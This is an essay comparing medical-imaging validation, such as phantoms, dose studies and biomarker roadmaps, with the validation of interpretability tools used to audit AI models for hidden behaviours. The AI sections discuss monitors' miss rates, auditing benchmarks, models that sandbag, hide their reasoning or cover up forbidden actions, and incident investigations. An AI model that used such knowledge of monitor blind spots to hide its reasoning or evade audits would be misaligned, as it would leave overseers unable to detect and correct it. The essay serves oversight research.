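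In *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT*, Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues (2019) measured the loss directly. They scanned 52 people with colorectal cancer twice during a single held breath, once at the standard dose and once at a dose 54% lower on average. Three radiologists, who did not know which scan was which, looked for lesions between 2 and 15 mm across. They detected 252 of 260 lesions (97%) at the standard dose and 212 (82%) at the reduced dose. Iterative reconstruction, used only for the reduced-dose images, did not make up the difference.

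The reference standard in that study could miss lesions. Two reviewers decided which lesions were real using the readers' marks, other scans and clinical records, so a lesion that appeared in none of these would not have been counted. That could make both percentages too high, but it does not explain why one was so much lower than the other.

Radiologists can also miss more at a reduced dose without realizing it. In *A Simulation Paradigm for Evaluation of Subtle Liver Lesions at Pediatric CT*, Ngo, Solomon and colleagues (2019) found that readers' performance on children's scans fell at 25% reduced dose while their confidence stayed the same.

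### The wrong measure as well as the wrong object

Part of the problem was the choice of measurement. In *Effect of Radiation Dose Reduction and Reconstruction Algorithm on Image Noise* (2017), Solomon, Marin and colleagues compared several measures on the same patients. They inserted 105 virtual liver lesions into the raw scan data of 21 people, reconstructed the images with filtered back projection and with a Siemens iterative algorithm, and asked 16 readers to find the lesions.

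| Measure | Effect of iterative reconstruction | Dose cut this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 53% lower | 78% |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio | 89% higher | 72% |
| Readers' accuracy | 2% higher | 16% |

The dose cuts for noise and contrast-to-noise ratio come from the square-root rule. Solomon and colleagues estimated the last figure from the readers' answers, with a margin of error of 13 points. The algorithm also reduced the lesions' contrast by 12% and their edge sharpness by 13%, and measuring noise does not detect either change.

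So noise was misleading even in real patients, and a phantom with suitable targets could have shown this in advance. Health Imaging, a trade publication, reported on a Mayo Clinic experiment in which Cynthia McCollough and colleagues scanned accreditation phantoms containing faint 6 mm objects. With iterative reconstruction, cutting the radiation dose by 25% or more made these objects undetectable. The review by Mileto and colleagues gives the same threshold, but McCollough co-wrote it, so the two sources are not independent.

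This suggests that when a tool looks good on a test model, researchers should check that they measured the auditor's actual task before they blame or credit the model. Better measurement would not remove every difference, however. Conzelmann and colleagues asked their radiologists to find lesions in both neck phantoms, and the results from the plain acrylic one still overstated the benefit of iterative reconstruction.

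### Where the dose savings held up

Iterative reconstruction did allow lower doses in ordinary practice. *Does Iterative Reconstruction Lower CT Radiation Dose* (Noël, Renger and colleagues, 2013) covers 14,854 examinations on one scanner in Munich between 2010 and 2012. The hospital installed an iterative algorithm after 15 months. The table gives average effective dose, which adjusts for how sensitive different organs are to radiation.

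| Examination | Before (mSv) | After (mSv) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.1 | 8.9 | −12% |
| Angiography of the aorta | 14.2 | 9.9 | −30% |
| Angiography of the lungs | 9.7 | 6.4 | −34% |
| Chest, abdomen and pelvis | 14.6 | 12.5 | −14% |
| Head, without contrast agent | 6.6 | 6.0 | Not significant |

The hospital lowered doses gradually, with three radiologists and two physicists meeting at least weekly to review the images and adjust the settings. The survey shows how far one careful department chose to cut doses, but Noël and colleagues did not assess the diagnostic quality of every examination, so they cannot rule out that the lower doses led to missed findings. Part of the dose reduction in lung angiography came from switching to a lower X-ray voltage near the end, which the algorithm made practical by removing the extra noise.

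The largest dose reductions came where contrast is high. An injected agent makes blood vessels much brighter than the surrounding tissue, so the main obstacle to seeing them is random noise, which the algorithm removes. Polyps in the bowel also stand out sharply because gas surrounds them. *Ultra‐low dose CT colonography with automatic tube current modulation* cites several patient studies in which radiologists saw polyps about as well after large dose cuts with iterative reconstruction. The noise measured in a water phantom is therefore a better guide to these examinations than to a search for faint metastases.

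Results for appendicitis were less consistent. The review *Low-Dose Abdominal CT for Evaluating Suspected Appendicitis* describes a comparison in 107 patients, in which radiologists preferred the look of the iterative images but diagnosed no better with them. The same research group later lowered the dose from 2 to 0.5 mSv with a newer algorithm.

Deep-learning reconstruction seems to be going through a similar history. In *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction*, 20 readers looked for faint lesions in a liver phantom. Compared with iterative reconstruction, the strongest deep-learning setting improved detection by 5.2 percentage points at 5 milligray and 9.8 points at 10 milligray. In patients, *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* found no significant difference between the two methods at any dose. Radiologists using deep-learning images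 detected 83.0% of lesions at the standard dose, 65.2% at a medium dose and 58.9% at a low dose. But *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* reports that, in patients scanned at a single dose, one of two readers found significantly more metastases with deep learning. Deep learning may improve detection in patients, but not by enough to offset a large dose cut.

### Simulated trials that matched human ones

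Some phantom tests have predicted patient results well. In 2018, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration simulated an entire clinical trial. The question was whether breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from many angles into a stack of slices, detects lesions better than ordinary digital mammography. A manufacturer had already compared the two in women. Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, describe the simulation, called VICTRE:

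1. A program generated 2,986 virtual breasts of four densities, each with its own random arrangement of fat, glands, ducts, vessels and ligaments.
2. In about two thirds of them, it inserted small masses and clusters of microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits that can indicate cancer.
3. A simulation of X-ray physics produced both kinds of image, based on the technical specifications of a real Siemens machine.
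4. Thirty computational readers, a type of model observer, scored each image for the presence of a lesion.

The table compares the advantage of tomosynthesis in the two trials, as a difference in AUC.

| Lesions | Simulated trial | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.059 | +0.043 |
| Masses | +0.090 | +0.065 |
| Microcalcifications | +0.027 | −0.047 |

The simulated trial would have led a regulator to the same overall decision as the human trial, but the two disagreed about microcalcifications. Their figures differ by 0.074, more than twice the standard error of the difference, so the disagreement is probably not due to chance. Badano and colleagues note that virtual patients do not move, which may have made tiny deposits look sharper than they would in a clinic. The human trial also included any lesion with a calcified part in its microcalcification group.

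VICTRE had several advantages over a scan of a water cylinder. Its simulated breasts varied as patients' do, and its readers had to detect lesions. It also compared two machines under the same conditions, so an error that affected both equally would largely cancel out. The absolute scores were too high, with ordinary mammography reaching an AUC of 0.90 in the simulation and 0.82 in the human trial.

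The researchers also took care not to tune their models to the result they were testing. They adjusted the lesions until mammography performed about as well as it had in published studies, and analysed tomosynthesis only after they had finalised every model. The predicted advantage of tomosynthesis was therefore a real prediction, although the researchers knew the outcome of the human trial. That trial was a strong reference because biopsies had confirmed cancer in 104 women.

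VICTRE still left out much of what radiologists do. It used one shape of mass and one calcification cluster, and it gave the computational readers the locations to check. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes VICTRE's results as comparing favourably with the human trial's, but notes that a trial with more than 100,000 patients is under way to compare the two technologies.

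A more recent simulation covered lung cancer screening, which the US National Lung Screening Trial had studied by comparing CT with chest X-rays. CVIT, Duke University's centre for virtual imaging trials, gave 294 virtual patients both examinations and had AI readers interpret them. The AUC was 0.92 for CT and 0.72 for X-rays. The preprint, *Virtual Lung Screening Trial (VLST)* (2024), called the study a replica of the national trial in its full title. The journal version, *Virtual lung screening trial (VLST)* (Tushar, Vancoillie and colleagues, 2025), describes it as "inspired by" the national trial and says that simulation can replicate "certain aspects" of clinical trials. The journal's wording is more accurate, because the national trial's main outcome was deaths from lung cancer and the simulation measured only detection.

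Researchers can also use simulated patients to test a program trained on real ones. Many AI classifiers for COVID-19 scored well on chest X-rays resembling their training images and poorly on independent ones. Their developers had often trained them on small datasets, or taken the infected and healthy cases from different hospitals, which lets a classifier learn to recognise the hospital. *Virtual versus reality* (Dahal, Tushar and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a test with simulated chest X-rays, where researchers know which pixels show disease. They can change the size of the pneumonia or the radiation dose and keep everything else the same. If a classifier's answers do not change with the size of the pneumonia, it is probably relying on something else, though it may be reacting to an unrealistic feature of the simulation.

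### Finding known causes in ordinary conversations

With an unmodified model, nobody can look up what a tool ought to report. Karvonen and colleagues addressed this in August 2026 with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and uses experiments to establish what affects it. It has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
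2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer. This question does not change for the rest of the investigation.
3. *Investigate.* An agent edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and another model counts how many show the behaviour. The agent tries roughly 10 to 15 edits, including some that test rival explanations.
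4. *Verify.* A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers kept investigations with an average score of at least 8 out of 10.

One investigation began when a user asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain an animation script. A function in the script, randomNum(max, min), takes a random number that is at least 0 and below 1, multiplies it by max, rounds the result down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded result is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Of Gemma's 30 answers, 26 gave the range as 2 to 9 or made an equivalent mistake.

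The agent renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b, and changed nothing else. The mistake then appeared in 1 of 30 answers. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also produced the mistake, while multiplier and offset suppressed it. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

Many such explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so the researchers turn the individual experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. They discard claims about edits with effects in between. Renaming the parameters lowered the error rate from 87% to 3%, so the claim about that edit is true.

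The wide gap between the thresholds makes it less likely that chance will produce a wrong label. With 30 answers before an edit and 30 after, the measured difference has a standard error of up to 13 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce a change of 50 points. Labels of "false" are less reliable. If an edit really lowered a rate from 65% to 35%, the measured change would still be 15 points or less about one time in nine. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating each experiment with a fresh version of the edit and dropping the roughly 10% of claims that did not reproduce. They also removed claims with vague causes and edits that changed more than one thing.

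### Three tools without uplift

The final test for Gemma contained 1,294 claims. An AI agent read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three had helped investigators in earlier work on implanted behaviours. The table gives each agent's AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

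| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with Opus 4.8 as the predictor. Allowing more calls or showing more tokens didn't help. Giving the agent the autoencoder's description of every token in a short conversation didn't help either, so poor choice of tokens can't be the whole explanation.

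The agents did use what they read. In one case, Gemma was asked for a small model on which to build a chatbot and recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. An agent estimated the probability that adding an explicit requirement to answer in natural language would change the recommendation. It lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25 after reading the natural-language autoencoder's output, which contained no sign that Gemma represented the difference between models that can write and models that cannot. The lower estimate was right, because the added requirement had no effect.

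In another conversation, the same tool misled the agent. A user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. The agent concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and lowered its probability for the claim from 0.56 to 0.32, even though the claim was true.

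Errors of this second kind were common enough to cancel the gains. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on claims where the edit had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on the others.

### Foreign content and missing links

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier successes to how a behaviour appears in the activations. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces of the implanted subject in the activations even when the model processes unrelated text. In one well-known test, researchers train a model to keep a secret word. An auditor can find the word by looking for concepts that are active just before the model answers but appear nowhere in the conversation.

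The randomNum conversation contains nothing comparably out of place. The names max and min, the function and the idea of a range are all in the prompt or the answer, so the agent learns nothing new from a tool that reports them. The agent needs to know how the names are linked to the mistake. The tools almost always described both the feature that an edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but they hardly ever connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder did so for only 3 of 479 true claims.

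It did produce weaker clues. A judge model found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. But the conversation already contained most of this information, and adding the clues to the agent's original prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001. In the terms used earlier, the tools detected concepts but did not identify causes.

This matters for how developers read their own audits. Anthropic's 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts in which tool readings connect test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Showing that the concept was present does not show that it influenced the choice. CHIVE gives a reason to be especially cautious about claims of influence, since an investigator may have supplied a connection that the tool's output did not contain. However, the tools and models differ, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's investigator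 makes this mistake.

### What the null result leaves open

Some of the limits come from the test's design. The agents could read activations but not change them, because an agent that steered the model or edited the prompt would nearly be running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The study therefore provides no evidence about steering. Karvonen and colleagues also tested only tools that read activations. The missing link might be in the model's weights or circuits, or in the activations in a form that current tools don't reveal.

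We also don't know the highest achievable score. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them, in which case even a perfect tool would gain little. In a related experiment, the researchers trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour. On new claims, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. The researchers also trained two smaller models on both their own and each other's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Training thus brought models up to the level of a strong outside reader but not clearly above it. This may be because little more is predictable, or because both methods miss information that would improve the predictions.

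CHIVE's questions also differ from the most important ones in an audit. Anyone who can query the model can find out what a prompt edit does, but auditors need tools for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues regard their test as a proxy and consider failure on it a bad sign for harder cases. That inference is reasonable for causal questions, but weaker for a tool that only has to report that some concept is present, since the tested tools did this well.

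The study also does not isolate the effect of implanting a behaviour. In the earlier games, an agent had to discover something hidden, while in CHIVE it has to say whether a particular edit would matter. The type of behaviour and the type of question changed together, so either could explain why the white-box tools gave no uplift. AuditBench had already shown that the benefit of these tools varies with the training method. Two experiments would separate the explanations. Researchers could train a model to make a chosen mistake in response to particular parameter names, then test agents on it with CHIVE's kind of question. If the tools failed there too, the question would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also have agents try to discover natural behaviours without a description of them.

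CHIVE covers frequent behaviour with a concrete cause, in two models of modest size. An auditor might use a natural-language autoencoder to scan thousands of transcripts for unusual readings and then check each one by other means. Karvonen and colleagues consider this a real use that their test does not cover.

### Tests between the phantom and the patient

Radiologists have developed intermediate tests that keep a real patient's anatomy but add some ground truth. Each test may have a counterpart for AI models, though the pairing is an inference.

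| Test in patients | What it establishes | Counterpart in an unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a simulated lesion to a stored scan | The lesion's size, contrast and position | Planting a cue in the prompt |
| Scanning the same person at several doses | The effect of dose alone | Sampling answers before and after one edit |
| Examining tissue after a biopsy or operation | What was in the body | Tracing an incident to its source in data or code |

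Planting a cue in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it avoids the side effects of training a model organism. In one version, researchers add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a multiple-choice question and sample the model's answers with and without it. If the share of B answers rises by at least 50 percentage points, they know the cue influenced the model, and a tool or an auditor can try to detect that influence. But an obvious cue may be easier to handle than whatever affects a model in use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that gained 35 points on planted cues but only 2 on more general questions.

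Imaging researchers check inserted lesions for a similar lack of realism. *Insertion of hepatic lesions into clinical photon counting* describes a way to add liver lesions to scans from a new type of CT detector. The researchers inserted copies of real lesions and plastic rods, and found no statistically significant difference in CT numbers between the copies and the originals. AI researchers could run a similar check when CHIVE shows that a user's remark changed an answer in one conversation. They could copy the remark into other conversations and compare the tool's readings with those from the original.

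Measuring the same patient repeatedly removes the effect of differences between people. *Dual-Source Single-Energy Multidetector CT Used to Obtain Multiple Radiation Exposure Levels* (2017) describes a way to obtain images at six exposure levels by setting a scanner's two X-ray tubes to different outputs. The researchers worked out the method on an accreditation phantom before using it to study liver metastases in patients. CHIVE's prompt edits follow the same logic at far lower cost. A complete investigation costs about two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

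Confirming a tool's finding with evidence from outside the tool is the strongest of these tests and the hardest to arrange. In a 2026 example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in other languages. Natural-language autoencoders helped researchers find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

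Karvonen and colleagues asked whether the tool had been needed to find the cause of the language switching. They described the switching without giving its cause, and asked older Claude models for their five best guesses, ten times each. Opus 4.1 named the cause first in 9 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.5 named it first in 3 and in its first three guesses in 6. For each of three other published findings from the same tool, both models named the cause in their first three guesses in at least 8 of 10 attempts. In one of these, a model kept repeating a wrong answer because it had memorised an incorrect label. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Even so, these cases are better evidence that the tool can support a correct explanation than that it can find one nobody would have considered.

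Published cases are also a selected sample, because a reading that didn't help explain an incident is less likely to appear in a paper. A developer could correct for this by recording the tool's reading of every incident before engineers start looking for the cause, then scoring the reading once they find it. The count would have to include incidents in which the tool reported nothing useful. Scoring readings from unrelated incidents against the same causes would show how often a vague description seems right by chance.

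## Ordering the stages and deciding how much an audit may rely on the tool

A developer rarely has time to run every test on a tool before an audit, and the results may conflict. The developer needs a way to decide which tests to run first and how much each result justifies relying on the tool. Doctors and regulators have several frameworks for making these decisions.

### Six levels of efficacy in radiology

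In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, Fryback and Thornbury (1991) arranged imaging studies in six levels. The last column of the table adds an inferred counterpart for interpretability tools.

| Level | What radiologists measure | Counterpart in a safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Sharpness and noise of the images | How closely an autoencoder rebuilds the activations |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Detection and false-alarm rates | The same |
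| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether the images change the physician's opinion | Whether the readings change the auditor's opinion |
| 4. Patient management | Whether they change the treatment plan | Whether they change the decision to release, retrain or restrict the model |
| 5. Patient outcome | Whether patients do better | Whether the released model does less harm |
| 6. Society | Costs and benefits overall | Whether the benefits justify the compute and staff time |

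Success at each level is necessary for success at the levels above it but does not guarantee it. A sharp, accurate scan may make no difference to the patient if the surgeon would have operated anyway. The agents in the CHIVE experiments changed their predictions after reading the tools' output, but the predictions did not become more accurate. If the only measure had been whether the agents changed their predictions, the tools would have appeared to succeed.

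The upper levels are hard to measure. In 1972 and 1973, researchers at the University of Michigan asked physicians for their diagnosis and their confidence in it, before and after an X-ray examination of the urinary tract. The researchers also wanted to know how the images affected treatment, but physicians balked at writing a treatment plan for a patient with blood in the urine who had not yet had the examination.

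Measuring this should be easier in a safety audit. A developer can run an investigator agent twice, once with the tool's readings and once without, and ask for a release recommendation each time. The agent carries no memory of the first run into the second. AuditBench and CHIVE measure whether agents reach the right answer about a model, but not what anyone would do in response.

### From research tool to clinical decisions

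*Imaging biomarker roadmap for cancer studies* (O'Connor, Aboagye and colleagues, 2016) describes how a new imaging biomarker comes to be used in medicine. An imaging biomarker is a measurement taken from one or more medical images, such as the size of a tumour. It has to cross one gap before researchers can use it to test hypotheses in trials, and a second before doctors can use it to decide how to treat a patient.

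A biomarker can be useful without crossing the second gap. K-trans, for example, describes how quickly an injected contrast agent passes from the blood into a tumour. In trials of ZD6126, a drug meant to attack tumours' blood vessels, K-trans measurements indicated that a biologically active dose would be higher than patients could tolerate, which effectively ended the drug's development. But studies have consistently failed to show that measuring K-trans before treatment helps predict how patients will fare.

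The share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat is trusted both in research and as a guide to treatment. For example, some cancer drugs damage the heart, and cardiologists define that damage as a fall in this share of at least 10 percentage points, to a value below 53%. An interpretability tool might be good enough for research uses, such as choosing the next experiment, but not for clearing a model for release.

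The roadmap has three tracks: technical performance, links to biology and patient outcomes, and cost-effectiveness. For blood tests, laboratories commonly fix the measurement procedure before studying patients. For imaging, O'Connor and colleagues recommend working on the tracks in parallel, because some technical questions, such as whether different hospitals get the same result, need large studies that come late. They also note that phantoms seldom fully represent technical performance in people.

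Each approval under the roadmap covers one purpose, because a biomarker that works for one type of cancer or class of drug may not work for another. Success in several settings does make the next approval quicker. O'Connor and colleagues accept that no biomarker is perfectly validated, so researchers have to identify and estimate the remaining uncertainty. Radiologists often fall short of even this standard. The *White paper on the current state of imaging biomarkers in paediatric oncology* reports that most imaging biomarkers still lack consistent validation.

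### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Manufacturers of medical devices sometimes submit computer simulations as evidence of safety. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a way to judge them that takes risk into account. In a webinar on the guidance, the FDA explained how to combine it with V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. (The letters stand for verification and validation.)

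Under V&V 40, the risk of relying on a simulation depends on how much the simulation influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence must be. The simulated breast-imaging trial VICTRE, for instance, would need less evidence if a regulator used it alongside a human trial than if it replaced one.

The guidance is for simulations based on physics or known mechanisms. It does not apply to standalone AI models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. But the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development uses the same two factors, which Clinical Leader (2025) calls model influence and decision consequence.

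These factors can differ greatly between two uses of the same interpretability tool. If a natural-language autoencoder's description prompts an engineer to read one more transcript, a mistake wastes a few minutes. If a lack of worrying descriptions is the main reason for giving a model access to a hospital's computers, a mistake could harm patients. The second use therefore needs far more evidence.

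### A ladder for interpretability tools

The ladder below is a proposal, not an established standard. It arranges the tests roughly from cheap and artificial to expensive and direct.

| Rung | What a pass permits | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Simple test models with certified contents | Further testing | Repair or drop the tool, unless the test model lacks something the tool needs |
| Varied, realistic test models | Research on models trained in similar ways | The tool may depend on traces of one training method |
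| Negative controls | Treating an alarm as a reason to investigate | An alarm carries little information |
| Blinded audits | Giving the tool to auditors as a routine aid | Auditors do as well without it, or cannot use what it reports |
| Unmodified models | Citing readings as supporting evidence on the kind of question tested | Success on implanted behaviours has not carried over |
| Monitoring in use | Continuing the current level of reliance | Suspend that reliance and repeat the test that covers the suspected fault |

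Each permission in the table applies only if the tool has also passed every test above it. Developers can start one test before finishing the previous one, since the roadmap's argument for parallel tracks applies here too. Negative controls in particular should be part of all the other tests.

Passing any one of these stages is not enough for an auditor to be reassured when the tool finds nothing. The auditor must know how often the tool misses the kind of behaviour they fear, as measured on models that resemble the one under audit.

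Published tools fall short at several of these stages. On the simple Pando models, only gradients and relevance patching helped. Activation oracles did much worse after the more realistic integrated training. Introspection adapters sometimes report sandbagging in models that don't sandbag.

In blinded audits, natural-language autoencoders helped agents find the root cause of one model's hidden objective. But white-box tools as a group improved results only on the easiest AuditBench models. A failed audit of this kind may also understate how well a tool works. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original Llama model's undesirable behaviors, so an agent could report a real problem and get no credit because nobody had implanted it.

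No tool tested in CHIVE gave any uplift on unmodified models. Anthropic nonetheless runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, so it has reached the bottom row of the table before the published evidence covers the rows above it. That can be defensible if an alarm only sends a transcript to a reviewer, but it is hard to defend if the absence of an alarm replaces some other check.

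### What silence is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden behaviour. The tool raises a false alarm on 10% of clean models and finds a hidden behaviour 51% of the time. If the tool reports nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour is

(0.10 × 0.49) / (0.10 × 0.49 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.049 / 0.859 ≈ 5.7%.

If the tool detects hidden behaviour only 22% of the time when it is present, a result that finds nothing lowers the chance of hidden behaviour from 10% to 8.8%. The table also gives the chance after a positive result and includes a much better tool for comparison.

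| Hidden behaviours the tool finds | Chance after silence | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.8% | 20% |
| 51% | 5.7% | 36% |
| 92% | 1.0% | 51% |

An alarm from either of the weaker tools at least doubles the developer's estimate of the chance of a hidden behaviour, which is a good reason to investigate, but getting no alarm from them is little reassurance. For a result with no alarm to lower that chance to 1%, a tool would have to find 92% of hidden behaviours without raising more false alarms.

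The 51% and 22% are AuditBench's average success rates on its easiest and hardest groups of models. They are only illustrative here, because they come from a task in which an agent had ten guesses to identify a model's behaviour, whereas an auditor may only have to decide whether something is wrong. The averages also include black-box tools. The 10% false-alarm rate is an assumption, since AuditBench has no clean models from which to measure one.

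Adding a second tool helps if its mistakes are independent of the first tool's. If two such tools each found 51% of hidden behaviours and both flagged nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour would fall to 3.2%. But two tools that read the same activations may well miss the same behaviours. If the second tool always gave the same result as the first, the chance would stay at 5.7%.

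### How many test models are enough

A tool with a failure rate f succeeds on n independent test models in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose it succeeds on all of them. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A perfect score on 56 independent models therefore bounds the failure rate at about 5%. AuditBench has 56 models, but they cover only 14 behaviours in four versions each. If a tool that finds flattery in one version also finds it in the other three, those four results count as one. A perfect score would then amount to 14 independent successes, and the bound would rise to about 19%.

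The difference matters when the tool finds nothing. With the same 10% starting chance of a hidden behaviour and 10% false-alarm rate, the chance that one is present would then be 0.6% if the miss rate were 5%, and 2.3% if it were 19%. The true number of independent cases is probably between 14 and 56, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the training method strongly affected the results for a given behaviour.

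These bounds also apply only if the tool had no failures. With six failures among 56 independent models, the bound rises to about 20%. The models also must not have been used to adjust the tool. A developer that tried twenty versions and reported only the best would get too low a bound, which is one reason O'Connor and colleagues ask researchers to report every analysis they planned, whatever the result.

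Neither bound covers untested kinds of model. All 56 AuditBench models come from narrow training of the same Llama model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make them easier to audit than models whose bad tendencies arise more diffusely. Testing a thousand more models of this type would tighten the bound for narrow implants in Llama, but it wouldn't show how well the tool works on other kinds of model. A developer with a fixed budget would usually learn more from a few models of a new kind, such as ones built by repeating a stage of normal training.

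### Retesting on a schedule and after changes

Hospitals keep using phantoms after they have accepted a scanner. Physicists rescan the same phantom on a schedule, and again after a repair or software upgrade, and compare the result with earlier ones. A simple phantom works well for this because the scanner only has to match its own past performance. If the measured T1 of a bottle of doped water was 825 milliseconds last month and is 870 today at the same temperature, something in the scanner has probably changed, though the bottle cannot show whether the T1 method is right in the brain.

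To take part in cancer trials, hospitals in Europe and North America that supply measurements from PET scans, which use a radioactive tracer, must calibrate their equipment regularly to keep their accreditation. In the United States, the National Cancer Institute has certified all its designated cancer centres for this kind of work and inspects them every year. O'Connor and colleagues say drift in biomarkers is inevitable as scanners improve. They advise researchers to mark which data came before and after a change, and to adjust for the difference.

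They also distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is agreement between measurements of the same subject with the same equipment, software and operators over a short time. Reproducibility is agreement when the equipment, operators or site differ. Each hospital should measure its own repeatability, because values taken from the literature are a source of error, but few do. Of 86 early trials between 2002 and 2012 that used K-trans and similar measures to study drugs that target blood vessels, 12 checked whether a second scan gave the same result.

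Interpretability researchers could apply the same routine to a fixed collection of test models, rerunning the tests whenever someone changes the tool, the investigator agent or the judge model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a change that would call for a rerun. The Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, relies on an average over many positions in a text, some of which add a lot of noise. A revised version sorts activations into groups and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings. It can directly replace the old lens, and in their tests it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

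That is an improvement, but it can distort comparisons between models. If a developer used the old lens on one model and the new lens on its successor, the successor might seem to have more hidden reasoning only because the new lens was better at finding it. Running both lenses on the older model would show how much of the difference comes from the tool.

A new model is a more serious change than a new version of a tool, much as installing a different scanner is more serious than upgrading the old one's software. Natural-language autoencoders, probes and sparse autoencoders are all trained on a particular model's activations, so a new model requires a newly trained tool. Auditors can't check the new tool on the old test models, because it doesn't read their activations.

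To retest properly, the developer has to implant behaviours in copies of the new model and repeat the negative controls on it. The developer can reuse the earlier documents, prompts and scoring instructions, so most of the remaining work is running the computations and checking that the implants worked. The developer could also measure reproducibility by training two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points. If the two classified a third of the transcripts differently, a modest change in the share of test-aware transcripts between models would be little evidence that the models themselves differed.

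### What developers say about relying on the tools

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus. Its long-term aim had been to explain neural networks completely, by splitting them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

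Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Part of Anthropic's reason is that the alternatives are getting worse. Auditors have relied heavily on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

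A monitor that supplements a model's readable reasoning has limited influence on a decision. As the reasoning becomes less informative, the monitor's influence grows, even if nobody decides to rely on it more, and it needs more evidence to support its use. A developer that follows the logic of V&V 40 would therefore reconsider the tool's role, as well as its accuracy, at each release.

Lindsey's second reason is the need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the situation drove its decision. The CHIVE results mainly concern the second question, and the tools did not help predict causes there. For that question at least, the need for the tools has grown faster than the published evidence that they can help.

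### Using tools only to suggest hypotheses

Full validation may be too slow. Clinical studies of an imaging biomarker typically follow patients for three to five years, while Anthropic alone published at least five system cards in 2026. A developer that completed every validation stage for each new autoencoder would have to delay its releases or do without the tool and lose its true leads along with the false ones.

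Some of the delay is avoidable. Training an autoencoder and building test models can begin on an early snapshot of a new model, and automated audits can run in parallel. But the final model may differ from the snapshot, and more computers may not speed up the search for natural behaviours with confirmed causes.

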